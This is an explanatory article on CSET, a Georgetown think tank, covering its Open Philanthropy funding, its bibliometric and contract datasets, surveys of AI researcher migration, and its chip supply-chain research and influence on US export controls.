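# CSET's data-driven model of AI policy research and its critics

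## What CSET is and why it was founded

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. Its researchers study how artificial intelligence, semiconductors and biotechnology affect national and international security, writing mainly for US officials. CSET opened in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker worried about the dangers of advanced AI. It became known for building its own datasets on research, talent and computer chips and using them to brief officials. Some critics say it did too little about the gravest risks of AI, others that it fueled a technological race with China, and others that its funders promoted fears of an AI apocalypse.

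CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, but Helen Toner, who helped found it and now runs it, told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that it has no tenure-track academics and does not write for academic journals. Its researchers look for questions that policymakers have to answer, then publish reports, brief congressional staff and agencies, and testify before committees. For 2023, CSET (2023) counted 63 full-time staff, more than 50 reports and more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers". The last figure includes about 300 media interviews and quotations, as well as about 300 briefings and eight testimonies. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists seven teams, which cover government and military uses of AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology, AI governance, the technical workforce, China's efforts to acquire foreign technology, and data.

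### The founding grant

CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. At the launch, he told Georgetown University that a new centre was needed because demand for policy analysis on AI had grown much faster than supply. The university announced CSET as the largest centre in the country for AI and policy.

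Most of the money that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) gives away comes from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Part of the movement prioritises existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future prospects. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers any harm on the scale of very many deaths or the breakdown of a society, including disasters from which humanity would recover. Wiblin and Harris noted in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (2019), an interview for 80,000 Hours, that the CSET grant was the largest Open Philanthropy had made. They also disclosed that the foundation supports 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism.

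### The funder's case

Open Philanthropy explained why it funded CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It believed that AI was one of very few fields of science that could change the world in unpredictable ways. It expected the change to be good on the whole, but saw risks from unintended consequences and deliberate misuse. If research kept moving quickly, it expected people to call on governments to act increasingly often. The effect of a large funding programme or a new set of rules would depend on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted good advisers in place early, and it did not tell them which policies to recommend.

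Open Philanthropy then considered the mistake that officials were most likely to make, drawing on *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Danzig argues that people in national security and foreign policy focus on technological superiority and equate it with security. A country can have the better weapon and still be in more danger, because superiority does not prevent accidents or deal with what Danzig calls emergent effects, which are properties of a whole system that cannot be found in any single part. He regards the First World War as an emergent consequence of the way states adapted to new technology.

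Open Philanthropy named two emergent effects that worried it, an arms race and a "use it or lose it" first strike, in which a state that expects to lose its weapons in a sudden attack has a reason to fire first. The foundation thought some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and emergent effects like these, and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse. Officials who understood the danger might act differently.

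The rest of Open Philanthropy's case for the grant depended on the people involved. It judged Matheny "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies", and leaders in defence and intelligence privately vouched for him. Open Philanthropy expected his team to give "safety-conscious" advice. It called the grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, in which a funder accepts many failures for a few very large successes.

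The weakest step in this reasoning is the idea that better information will lead officials to show restraint. An official who learns more about Chinese AI research, or about which companies make the machines inside chip factories, can use that knowledge to avoid an arms race or to compete harder in one. Open Philanthropy relied on its choice of advisers as a safeguard and set out no measure of whether officials had come to take accidents and arms races more seriously. CSET's staff reviewed the text before the foundation published it, so it is best read as the case that both parties were willing to make in public.

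Open Philanthropy acknowledged that knowledge of advanced AI was so speculative in 2019 that useful advice might not yet be possible. It also worried that heavy government involvement, especially regulation, might come too early and do harm, and that CSET could prompt it simply by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. It trusted CSET to speak carefully on this point. It also admitted that its case for supporting CSET depended heavily on Matheny, and said it "would need to reconsider" its support if he left.

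Jordan Schneider, who hosts a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, has made a stronger version of that last point. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), he suggested that CSET exists only because of Matheny. These funders, he said, had paid no attention to the security risks of China's progress in AI until someone they trusted persuaded them. Toner, whom he was interviewing, neither confirmed nor denied it. The grant page supports the claim that the funders relied on Matheny, but not the rest. The dangers Open Philanthropy described there were accidents and arms races, and it did not present Chinese progress as a reason for the grant.

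### What the goals left out

CSET's founders set three goals, which Open Philanthropy listed on the same page. They would assess technological developments around the world, focusing mainly on countries of interest to US policymakers. They would also write reports and give briefings with practical policy options, and prepare staff, students and faculty for important policy jobs. The founders did not mention catastrophic risk, accidents or arms races in any of these goals.

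Toner's accounts of the founding are similar. In the 2019 interview, she described the mission as providing good analysis and recommendations at the intersection of emerging technology and national security, starting with AI. When she became director in 2025, she told CSET that it had set out in 2019 to work out how to use AI effectively and securely, how to build a workforce that understands it, what responsible competition looks like, and how AI changes the security environment. Safety is relevant to these questions, but a researcher could work on all of them without studying catastrophic risks.

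Open Philanthropy files the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", a programme within its Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio, but its argument for the grant uses neither "catastrophic" nor "existential". The later dispute over CSET, including the charge that it neglected existential risk, stems from the difference between the funder's motive and the centre's stated job. Readers who start from the motive will ask why CSET published so much on Chinese talent and chips, even though CSET did what its stated goals promised.

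In June 2019, during CSET's first months, Toner testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress had set up to look for risks in dealings with China. She prepared her answers from draft reports that her colleagues were already writing. She told Wiblin and Harris that her main message was that AI is a broad, general-purpose set of technologies whose researchers share most of their advances openly, and that commissioners who thought of it as a widget to lock inside US borders would make bad recommendations. She used a question about rivalry to argue against a crude form of it. Open Philanthropy hoped informed advisers would do roughly this, though one hearing cannot show that the approach worked in general.

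### How CSET works and whom it hired

Toner told ChinaTalk that the founders also wanted to show other think tanks a different way to operate. The most unusual part was an in-house data science team. Its members maintain large datasets on scientific papers, financial flows and job postings, and publish some of the results free online through the Emerging Technology Observatory. In *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice*, an extract from a Fast Company interview that CSET posted, Toner called this team the core of CSET's model. CSET's *Our Team* page lists data scientists, software engineers and a survey researcher alongside the policy analysts.

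CSET also employs China specialists and runs its own translation service. By the end of 2023 the service had translated 510 documents into English, most of them from Chinese, and had made 192 of the translations public, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan. Some projects combine this expertise with data analysis, such as a 2025 study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military. Its documents had to be read in Chinese, and a China specialist working alone would have struggled to sort so many. Toner thinks rivals have since copied the approach. She pointed to the RAND Corporation's large effort on emerging technology and to translations and data graphics at the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

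CSET's funding came almost entirely from one donor. Many think tanks depend on a succession of commissioned projects, but Dewey Murdick, by then CSET's director, told readers in a 2021 statement that its funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables.

CSET hired its first staff mostly from government. Open Philanthropy's page has profiles of Matheny and seven colleagues, and five of the eight had held government posts. Murdick had been an IARPA manager and chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the Central Intelligence Agency's Open Source Enterprise. Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Of the eight, only Toner came from Open Philanthropy.

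CSET's link with effective altruism was weak among most of its staff and stronger among its leaders. Toner, the first director of strategy, describes herself as coming from the AI safety community. Matheny had spent years in global health, and Open Philanthropy believed that he broadly shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. But in 2025 Toner said that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, is coming soon and will change everything. CSET has no house view, and its researchers may disagree in public on contested questions, so a single report is poor evidence of what the centre as a whole believes about catastrophic risk.

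### Leaders and donors since 2021

Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021. In August it added $38.92 million over three years for general support, although CSET announced the increase as $42 million. By then Matheny had left for the White House and Murdick had replaced him. The foundation had said in 2019 that it would reconsider its support if Matheny left, but its short notice of the August grant gives no reason for continuing. In *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, a report in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, Murdick called the first grant "basically a risk" and the new one a validation of the centre's work.

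Murdick led CSET for nearly five years. Toner succeeded him on an interim basis on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She was still interim when she testified to the Senate in April 2026, but by August 2026 her CSET staff profile, *Helen Toner*, listed her as Executive Director. She leads about 50 people, with Cara LaPointe as director of analysis.

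The funding has changed more than the leadership. Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million in CSET's first five years, according to CSET's list of donors. The next largest donors, the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, gave between $1 million and $6 million each. Even if every other donor on the list gave the maximum in its bracket, Open Philanthropy supplied over four-fifths of the total. Murdick promised at the end of 2023 to find more sources of funding. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists Microsoft, Google Research and the National Science Foundation among the smaller donors.

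The most recent donor list covers gifts made in 2025, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is on it. CSET may still have been spending the earlier grants that year, since the 2021 agreement ran to 2025, and the list does not show whether the foundation has given again in 2026. Replacing the foundation's funding would be hard. The August 2021 grant alone came to about $13 million a year, while the Hewlett Foundation's October 2024 grant was $275,000 for twelve months. The largest donors of 2025, at $1 million or more each, were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave between $100,000 and $1 million, and Apple and the defence contractor Leidos gave less than $100,000 each. Donors of less than $15,000 included Danzig, whose report had shaped the original case for CSET, and Nvidia, which makes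 the AI chips whose sale to China CSET's analysts study.

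## What counts of papers, patents and people can show

Much of CSET's research starts from counts of scientific papers, patents, people or contracts. Bibliometrics measures research by counting publications, citations and authors. When CSET launched the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) in October 2022, it argued that the world had more information about science than ever, but even the richest organisations might struggle to clean and make sense of it. The ETO opened with three free tools: the Map of Science, a dashboard of AI activity by country, and a guide to the chip supply chain.

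### How the Map of Science works

The Map draws on CSET's Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million papers. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the corpus, the records come from five sources, including the free database OpenAlex and the commercial database The Lens. The same paper often appears in several sources, so the software removes duplicates. It strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts, then treats two records as the same paper if they match on at least two of four items: title, abstract, reference list and DOI, a digital identifier. One match is enough if the records also share a year or author surnames. Records from the same year with nearly identical text also count as duplicates. CSET chose these rules by testing different versions on pairs of records that people had already labeled as duplicates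 or not.

CSET then sorts the papers into research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another or have similar text. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the clusters, a language model turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar numbers. CSET links papers that have similar numbers or cite each other, forming one large network. The Leiden algorithm then divides the network into groups. It looks for the division with the highest modularity, which measures how far the number of links inside groups exceeds what chance would predict.

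The algorithm involves some randomness, so two runs can put the same paper in different clusters. CSET therefore sets aside very recent papers, papers with few citation links, and any links that make the result change from run to run, then runs the algorithm again on what remains. It then moves the papers in every cluster of fewer than 50 to the clusters they are most strongly linked to, and puts back the papers it had set aside. This produces about 92,000 clusters.

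Software labels each cluster by subject, comparing the text of each paper with Wikipedia articles on 281 fields, such as radiochemistry and media studies, and picking the most common fields in the cluster. Country labels are based on the addresses of the authors' employers, and Google's Gemini model writes a title and summary. The growth rating, explained in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Map, ranks a cluster's growth over the past three years against that of all other clusters. A separate model predicts which clusters will grow by at least 8 percent a year over the next three years, and currently selects about one in twenty.

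A user can therefore find a narrow topic, such as keeping power grids running during natural disasters, and see who publishes most on it without guessing the right search terms. The Map is less useful for tracking how research changes over time. *Gauging impact with the Map of Science and bibliometrics* (2024) describes about 110,000 clusters built from citations alone. CSET added text similarity in December 2025, and the new Map has about 18,000 fewer clusters. Anyone who compared the two versions could mistake this change of method for a change in science. The ETO itself warns that the clusters are a snapshot and that a human expert might have grouped some papers differently.

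### Names and rankings

To rank countries or institutions, CSET must first work out which names refer to the same organisation, a task called entity resolution. One author may give her employer as Google, another as Google UK and a third as a team within Google Research. Toner told ChinaTalk that the software has to recognise both "Google London" and "DeepMind" as Google, and that CSET's method, which uses language models, had far outperformed earlier ones. When entity resolution fails, an organisation's papers are split among several names, so it drops in the ranking and a rival whose authors all use the same name rises.

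Some of this splitting remains. The ETO says the corpus does not group divisions under their parent companies, so Google Research and Google Cloud Services count separately unless a user adds them together. Other errors come from the source data. OpenAlex found that it had filed 85,611 papers under "Journal of the American Medical Association" as if it were a separate journal from JAMA. CSET also has no country for 28 percent of the distinct organisations in its corpus.

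The choice of measure and gaps in the data can change which country appears to lead in AI research. In an invented example, Country A publishes 10,000 AI papers in a year and Country B publishes 6,000, but among the most-cited 10% of AI papers, 800 come from A and 1,200 from B. A leads on all papers and B leads on highly cited papers. Both rankings are valid, since the first reflects the size of a research community and the second reflects how much attention its work receives. But if 500 of B's highly cited papers come from organisations with no recorded country, B's count falls to 700 and A appears to lead on both measures.

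Citation counts also favour some subjects. The ETO's standard citation score compares a paper with all others from the same year, whatever their field, so a paper in a field where authors cite heavily tends to score higher than an equally good paper in a field where they cite less.

### Where AI researchers want to live

As well as studying papers, CSET's researchers have used surveys to study people. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, ran with support from CSET. In September and October 2019 the centre emailed 3,030 people who had presented papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17 percent) completed the survey.

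Survey respondents chose the countries they had a greater than 25 percent chance of moving to within three years. Among those living outside the United States, 58 percent chose the United States. The figures were 35 percent for the United Kingdom, 28 percent for Canada and 10 percent for China. About half of the respondents with a first degree from China said they might move there, compared with around 5 percent of the others.

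Nearly 70 percent of respondents in the United States called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to AI research in the country, compared with 44 percent in the United Kingdom and 16 percent in China. Zwetsloot and colleagues concluded that the United States has no trouble attracting AI researchers and that its main obstacle is its own immigration rules. This supports making visas easier to get.

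The low response rate is a concern, so the researchers looked up 446 people who had not replied and compared them with those who had. The two groups were similar in gender, region and most other respects, although respondents were slightly more likely to be academics and were cited slightly less. The researchers could not check whether people who disliked the United States had ignored the survey. They also acknowledged that visas might seem a smaller problem in other countries because employers there want fewer foreign researchers.

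Visas play a smaller role in the respondents' own reasons for moving. When asked what mattered when they considered a move, 91 percent chose professional opportunities and 47 percent chose easy immigration or incentives in the new country. Only 24 percent chose immigration difficulties where they already lived, though the share was about 40 percent among apparent non-citizens in the United States.

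### How many foreign graduates stay

A stated plan to move is weaker evidence than an actual move. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) estimated how many foreign nationals stayed in the United States after earning doctorates there in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). It used a 2017 National Science Foundation survey with a sample of 124,580 people with American doctorates. About 178,000 foreign nationals earned STEM doctorates in the United States between 2000 and 2015, and 77 percent of them still lived in the country in February 2017. The rate was 90 percent for Chinese graduates, 87 percent for Indian graduates and 66 percent for graduates from other countries.

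These numbers were relevant to two disputes over immigration. Some policymakers wanted to give fewer visas to Chinese science students, arguing that too many went home and worked against American interests. Corrigan and colleagues called the fear of a "reverse brain drain" largely unfounded, at least for PhD graduates. The other dispute was over green cards, which give permanent residence. People from any one country can receive no more than 7 percent of green cards each year, and one projection put the wait for an Indian who applied in 2020 at more than 80 years. In February 2022 the House of Representatives approved an exemption for people with STEM doctorates. The high stay rates suggested that the exemption would help people who were already settling in the country, though it was still unclear whether it would become law when CSET published.

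A stay rate cannot settle the security question, because around 5,000 of the Chinese graduates had left and the survey does not show what they did next. Corrigan told Axios in 2022 that research security was still a concern. Axios also pointed out that the analysis left out people with bachelor's and master's degrees.

In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025), Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues criticised the survey data behind such stay-rate estimates. The National Science Foundation samples only about a tenth of past graduates, and it reaches fewer of those who live abroad. If leavers are harder to find, the estimated stay rate may be too high. Corrigan and colleagues had begun with the 2019 survey but went back to the 2017 one after the foundation warned them about missing replies from abroad.

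Shvadron and colleagues instead used later papers to trace people who had earned American doctorates between 1980 and 2019, and found that 10 percent had left the United States within five years and 25 percent within 15. These figures include Americans, who make up more than half of graduates, so they can't be compared directly with CSET's estimate that 23 percent of foreign graduates had left. If nearly all of those who left were foreign, about half of the foreign graduates would have left within 15 years, compared with only 27 percent of CSET's oldest group, who graduated between 2000 and 2003.

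Differences between the samples may explain much of the gap. Shvadron and colleagues counted only graduates with at least five papers, so a foreign engineer who joined an American company and stopped publishing would probably not appear in their data. They regard their results as consistent with the surveys. By either method, most foreign graduates stay for at least the first several years, though how many stay permanently is less certain.

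### The Chinese military's suppliers

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) counts purchases, using public notices of contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. The researchers first searched for a long list of Chinese terms related to AI, then put each notice through two tests. One test looked for a second set of keywords in the project's title. In the other, an OpenAI model judged the notice against a written definition. If the tests disagreed, a person read the notice and decided. The title keywords included words as broad as "data" and "server", so the model's judgement mattered a good deal.

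This left 2,857 notices and 1,560 winners. The researchers looked more closely at organisations that had won at least two contracts. Crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations reduced the number of these from 439 to 338. This step matters for organisations such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose institutes together won 92 contracts, more than any other research institution, although its Institute of Automation won only five and its Shenyang Institute of Automation only four.

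Of the 338 organisations, 243 were what McFaul and colleagues call nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that report no state ownership. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. State-owned companies won fewer but much larger contracts, worth $243 million in total, compared with $101 million for the nontraditional vendors. Eleven of the top 15 suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector.

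Civilian universities also won contracts, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong University and seven for Tsinghua University. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by their links to the military. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, the institute had rated 14 as medium or low risk and had not listed another eight. American universities that use such lists to choose partners could therefore miss some of the PLA's suppliers.

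The study is good evidence that the PLA buys AI-related goods from a wide range of organisations, but weaker evidence that private companies have entered the Chinese defence industry. The researchers relied on what companies disclose about their owners, and they think many of the nontraditional vendors have hidden or informal ties to the state. They also lacked prices for about a quarter of the notices. The rest totalled $535.5 million, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

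The trend is also unclear. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is a rise of 20 percent, although McFaul and colleagues report 16 percent. They concluded that the PLA had significantly expanded its buying, but it may also have put more of its notices online.

In its annual report for 2025, CSET went further and said it was using these records to assess what China will do "before they do it". Award notices alone do not support this, because they record purchases that the PLA has already made. Requests for bids are more suitable, and CSET used them in 2026 in *China's Military AI Wish List*. The PLA was asking for systems to recognise faces and gaits, recover deleted data, and make and detect deepfakes. These requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but a supplier may fail to deliver a working system.

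### From papers to patents

Many patents cite scientific papers, so they offer another way to follow research into use. Shvadron and colleagues used these citations to study which countries benefit from American-trained scientists. American patent owners made about 70 percent of the patent citations to papers that scientists wrote before leaving the United States. For papers the same scientists wrote after leaving, the American share was 50 percent, while their new countries' share rose from about 2 percent to 10 percent. The United States therefore loses some of the benefit of a scientist's work when the scientist leaves, but it still uses that work more than the scientist's new country does.

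CSET is now trying to make such links easier to study. *Project Atlas*, which Google.org funds, aims to use language models to extract information from papers and patents, describe the world's research and spot new areas early. One result is the Map of Patents, which CSET built in much the same way as the Map of Science. It groups patents from 107 patent authorities into more than 116,000 clusters, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. CSET combines filings of the same invention in different countries, then links patents by citations, similar text and the subject codes that examiners assign. The map shows how often the patents in a cluster cite papers, compared with other clusters in the same industry. The Map of Science shows how many patents cite a given group of papers.

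The methods are still developing. In May 2026 CSET brought together 16 experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofits to suggest new ways to connect papers with patents and to describe the connections in pictures or words. *Creating ATLAS*, which CSET published in September, summarizes their discussion. CSET's researchers have already used the patent clusters to study how research funded by the National Institutes of Health leads to papers and patents.

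A patent that cites a paper suggests that the research was relevant to an invention, but not that anyone has sold or used the invention. The Map of Patents includes applications that patent offices may never grant, and leaves out classified patents and anything a company keeps secret. Patent offices are also slow, so the ETO advises caution about data from the last few years.

### What the counts miss

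These datasets measure activity more directly than capability. A country that publishes thousands of AI papers may still be unable to build a leading model, and a company can build one while publishing very little. The ETO acknowledges that companies and armed forces may never write up some of their research, and that it cannot tell how much it is missing. This is a serious gap for CSET, which advises on national security, because secret military and commercial work may matter most to its readers.

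Chinese research is harder still to measure, because many papers appear only in journals based in China, and the ETO and other foreign organisations have lost access to sources that used to cover them. The ETO tells users not to draw firm conclusions about Chinese research from the Map. A low Chinese count may mean only that CSET lacks access to the papers. A high count is more informative, since the missing papers could only add to it.

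The data for recent years may also be materially incomplete, and the ETO's rule of thumb is that this applies to the latest two years. Several generations of AI models can appear in that time, so the Map is better for finding established lines of research than for judging who is ahead now.

Results also depend on what counts as AI. To identify AI papers, CSET trained a model on arXiv, an online archive where authors label their work by subject. It applied the model only to papers from 2010 onwards with an English title or abstract. The Map treats a cluster as AI research if at least 10 percent of its recent papers are labelled AI, and users can change that threshold. The contracts study used a much broader definition, which includes data collection and hardware that may enable AI. A university's AI papers and its AI contracts may therefore have little in common.

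In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that how widely a general-purpose technology spreads through an economy matters more to national power than who invents it. If he is right, a country could lead every ranking of AI papers and still fall behind one that uses AI in more factories, offices and hospitals. Toner made a related point about armed forces when she told ChinaTalk that using AI to change how a military fights is "an adoption challenge". CSET's contract data come closer to measuring adoption than its counts of papers do, but they show only what the PLA has bought, not whether soldiers use the systems or whether the systems work.

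## Chip supply chains and CSET's influence in Washington

CSET's best-known research is about computer chips, and it measures dependence on suppliers rather than activity, such as the number of papers and patents. Its analysts looked for chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can stop a buyer by refusing to sell. Between 2019 and 2021 Saif Khan, a CSET research fellow, argued in a series of reports that China could not make advanced chips without foreign machines. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale of those machines to China. Both those who credit CSET with influence and those who blame it for an arms race point to this sequence.

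### How Khan mapped the industry

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) applies the method most fully. It divides chip production into design, fabrication, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. It then lists the inputs to these stages: machines, materials, design software, and core IP (licensed pieces of ready-made designs).

Fabrication takes place in factories called fabs. One machine lays a film of material on a disc of silicon. A photolithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate to draw a circuit in a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the film. The fab repeats this for each layer, and a chip may have dozens.

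For each segment, Khan and colleagues estimated how much of the industry's value it adds and what share of the market each country's companies hold. Some of their figures, which describe 2019, were:

| Segment | Share of value | US | Japan | Europe | South Korea | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 10% | 8% | 22% | 19% | 7% |
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 6% | 5% |
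| Fabrication tools | 14.9% | 44% | 29% | 23% | 2% | <1% | 1% |
| Assembly, testing, packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 7% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 14% |
| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | 3% | 0% | <1% | 0% | <1% |

China's share of the whole industry is 6 percent when its share of each segment is weighted by that segment's value. Fabrication contributes 2.7 percentage points, design 1.5, assembly and testing 1.3, and everything else about half a point. China's vulnerability is much clearer in the figures for fabrication tools than in this total. Chinese companies had 1 percent of that market, while American, Japanese and European companies had 96 percent.

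A low market share does not by itself create a chokepoint. South Korea had only 2 percent of the tool market but still ran some of the world's best fabs, because foreign toolmakers were willing to sell to it. Khan and colleagues therefore also rated China's ability to make dozens of individual products, from high to minimal. They called a product a chokepoint if China's ability was low or minimal and only the United States and its allies made what advanced chip production required. The most important chokepoints were extreme ultraviolet and argon fluoride immersion scanners, two kinds of photolithography machine.

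The ratings are the authors' own judgements, so they are weaker evidence than the market shares. The market shares are also imperfect because they assign each company to the country of its headquarters, though many American companies have large operations in China.

ETO's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* points out that software and intellectual property are easier to transfer and use than physical equipment, which makes chip design harder to control over the long term. Design software still looks like a better chokepoint than machines in one respect, because American companies had 96 percent of the market. The United States had no leading maker of photolithography machines, so it needed other governments to refuse sales as well.

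### From the map to the advice

Export controls restrict the sale of certain goods or technology abroad. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) argued that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could use them together to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Without foreign machines, Khan and Flynn thought, the country would have almost no chance of building advanced fabs, or of keeping them running, for as far ahead as they could predict.

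In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) proposed that the United States and its allies refuse almost all licences to export the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, along with certain materials and software. China was spending about $15 billion a year on subsidies for its chip industry. Early on, 65 percent of the money went to fabs and only 8 percent to equipment and materials, so the new fabs would have to keep buying foreign machines. Under Khan's proposal, China would have to keep importing its best chips, and the countries selling them would have a say in how it used them.

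Khan advised the allies to block sales of the chips themselves for purposes such as nuclear weapons design, military AI and surveillance, but to "broadly permit" sales for peaceful commercial use. He also warned against acting alone where a buyer could turn to another supplier. CSET expected the equipment makers to lose revenue at first, but its *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* predicted that they would recover as the United States and its allies built new fabs to meet world demand.

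### What the government did

The controls of 7 October 2022 covered chipmaking equipment as well as advanced chips, as the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* describes. The equipment controls followed Khan's advice closely, but the administration departed from it in two ways. It acted without the support of any other country, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023). Its ban on advanced AI chips also applied to every buyer in China, including those with harmless commercial uses, as CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) objected.

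Khan had been right that the United States would need allies. WIRED reported in *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* that the administration had to get help from Japan and the Netherlands to make the controls effective. The chip ban also had a loophole, and Nvidia sold China slightly slower chips that the Commerce Department considered nearly as good for training AI models, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, or CSIS (2025). The government tightened the rules in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025.

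Analysts disagree about how well the equipment controls worked. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that the controls significantly set back China's production of AI chips. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that they "turbocharged" China's efforts to replace American tools and diverted revenue from American toolmakers, the long-term harm that CSET did not expect.

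Chinese suppliers might have displaced foreign ones even without export controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points to Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which came to use more than 95 percent local parts. It attributes China's different results in chipmaking equipment mainly to how hard the machines are to make. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, also dated the push for self-reliance to before 2022, tracing it to the first Trump administration's actions against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei.

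The second Trump administration has loosened chip controls. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the Biden rules, but dropped the ban after Nvidia's chief executive lobbied the president, according to Phenomenal World (2025). It later allowed sales of the H200, a more powerful chip. Many people worried about AI risk opposed that decision, though alesziegler found their arguments unconvincing (*alesziegler's quick takes*, Effective Altruism Forum).

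As of spring 2026, officials were justifying wider chip sales as a way to make the world run on American technology. The H20 and H200 decisions concerned chips, not chipmaking equipment. In that respect, policy has moved back towards Khan's plan, which would have allowed most commercial chip sales on conditions that depended on how China used the chips.

### Evidence that CSET had influence

The timing is consistent with CSET's influence, but CSET was not the only body giving this advice. The National Security Commission on AI had also recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, preferably together with Japan and the Netherlands, as Abdelhady (2020) reported that January in *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*. Khan and Flynn's paper came out three months later. The two bodies were not fully independent, because Jason Matheny ran CSET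 while serving on the commission. The government also had earlier controls to build on, since the first Trump administration had restricted exports to particular companies, notably Huawei (*Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025).

Staff moves are the best-documented link between CSET and the controls. Matheny served simultaneously as deputy assistant to the president for national security, coordinator for technology at the National Security Council, and a deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024). Ben Buchanan, another former CSET researcher, led AI initiatives from the office of the White House chief of staff, according to his host's introduction at a CSIS event (2024).

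Khan joined the National Security Council in April 2021, three months after publishing his plan. Jacob Davis, a critic of CSET, gave that date in a 2023 article for the socialist magazine Jacobin. *Ben_West's Quick takes* (2021), a running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the article at length. In *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, Davis (2025) writes that by January 2025 Khan was a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, which writes the controls. Davis also names two other CSET alumni at the department, Emily Weinstein and Will Hunt.

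Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, including Matheny, Buchanan and Chhabra. This is good evidence that CSET alumni helped make the policy, but weaker evidence that CSET's research changed it, because an administration that already wanted controls had reason to hire people who favoured them. Khan was also working at the White House, by Davis's account, when the government issued rules that departed from his published advice, so either he had changed his mind or others overruled him.

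In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said that Chhabra and Khan deserved "tremendous credit" for their work as officials on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. He distinguished that law from the export controls.

CSET's staff also made their case to Congress. Matheny urged controls on chipmaking equipment before the House Budget Committee in September 2020, and Khan did the same before the Senate in March 2021. Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, reviewed CSET's testimony in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) and found it thoughtful, but could not tell whether it had affected policy. Committees often choose witnesses because they already know their views, and the Commerce Department, not Congress, issued the 2022 rules.

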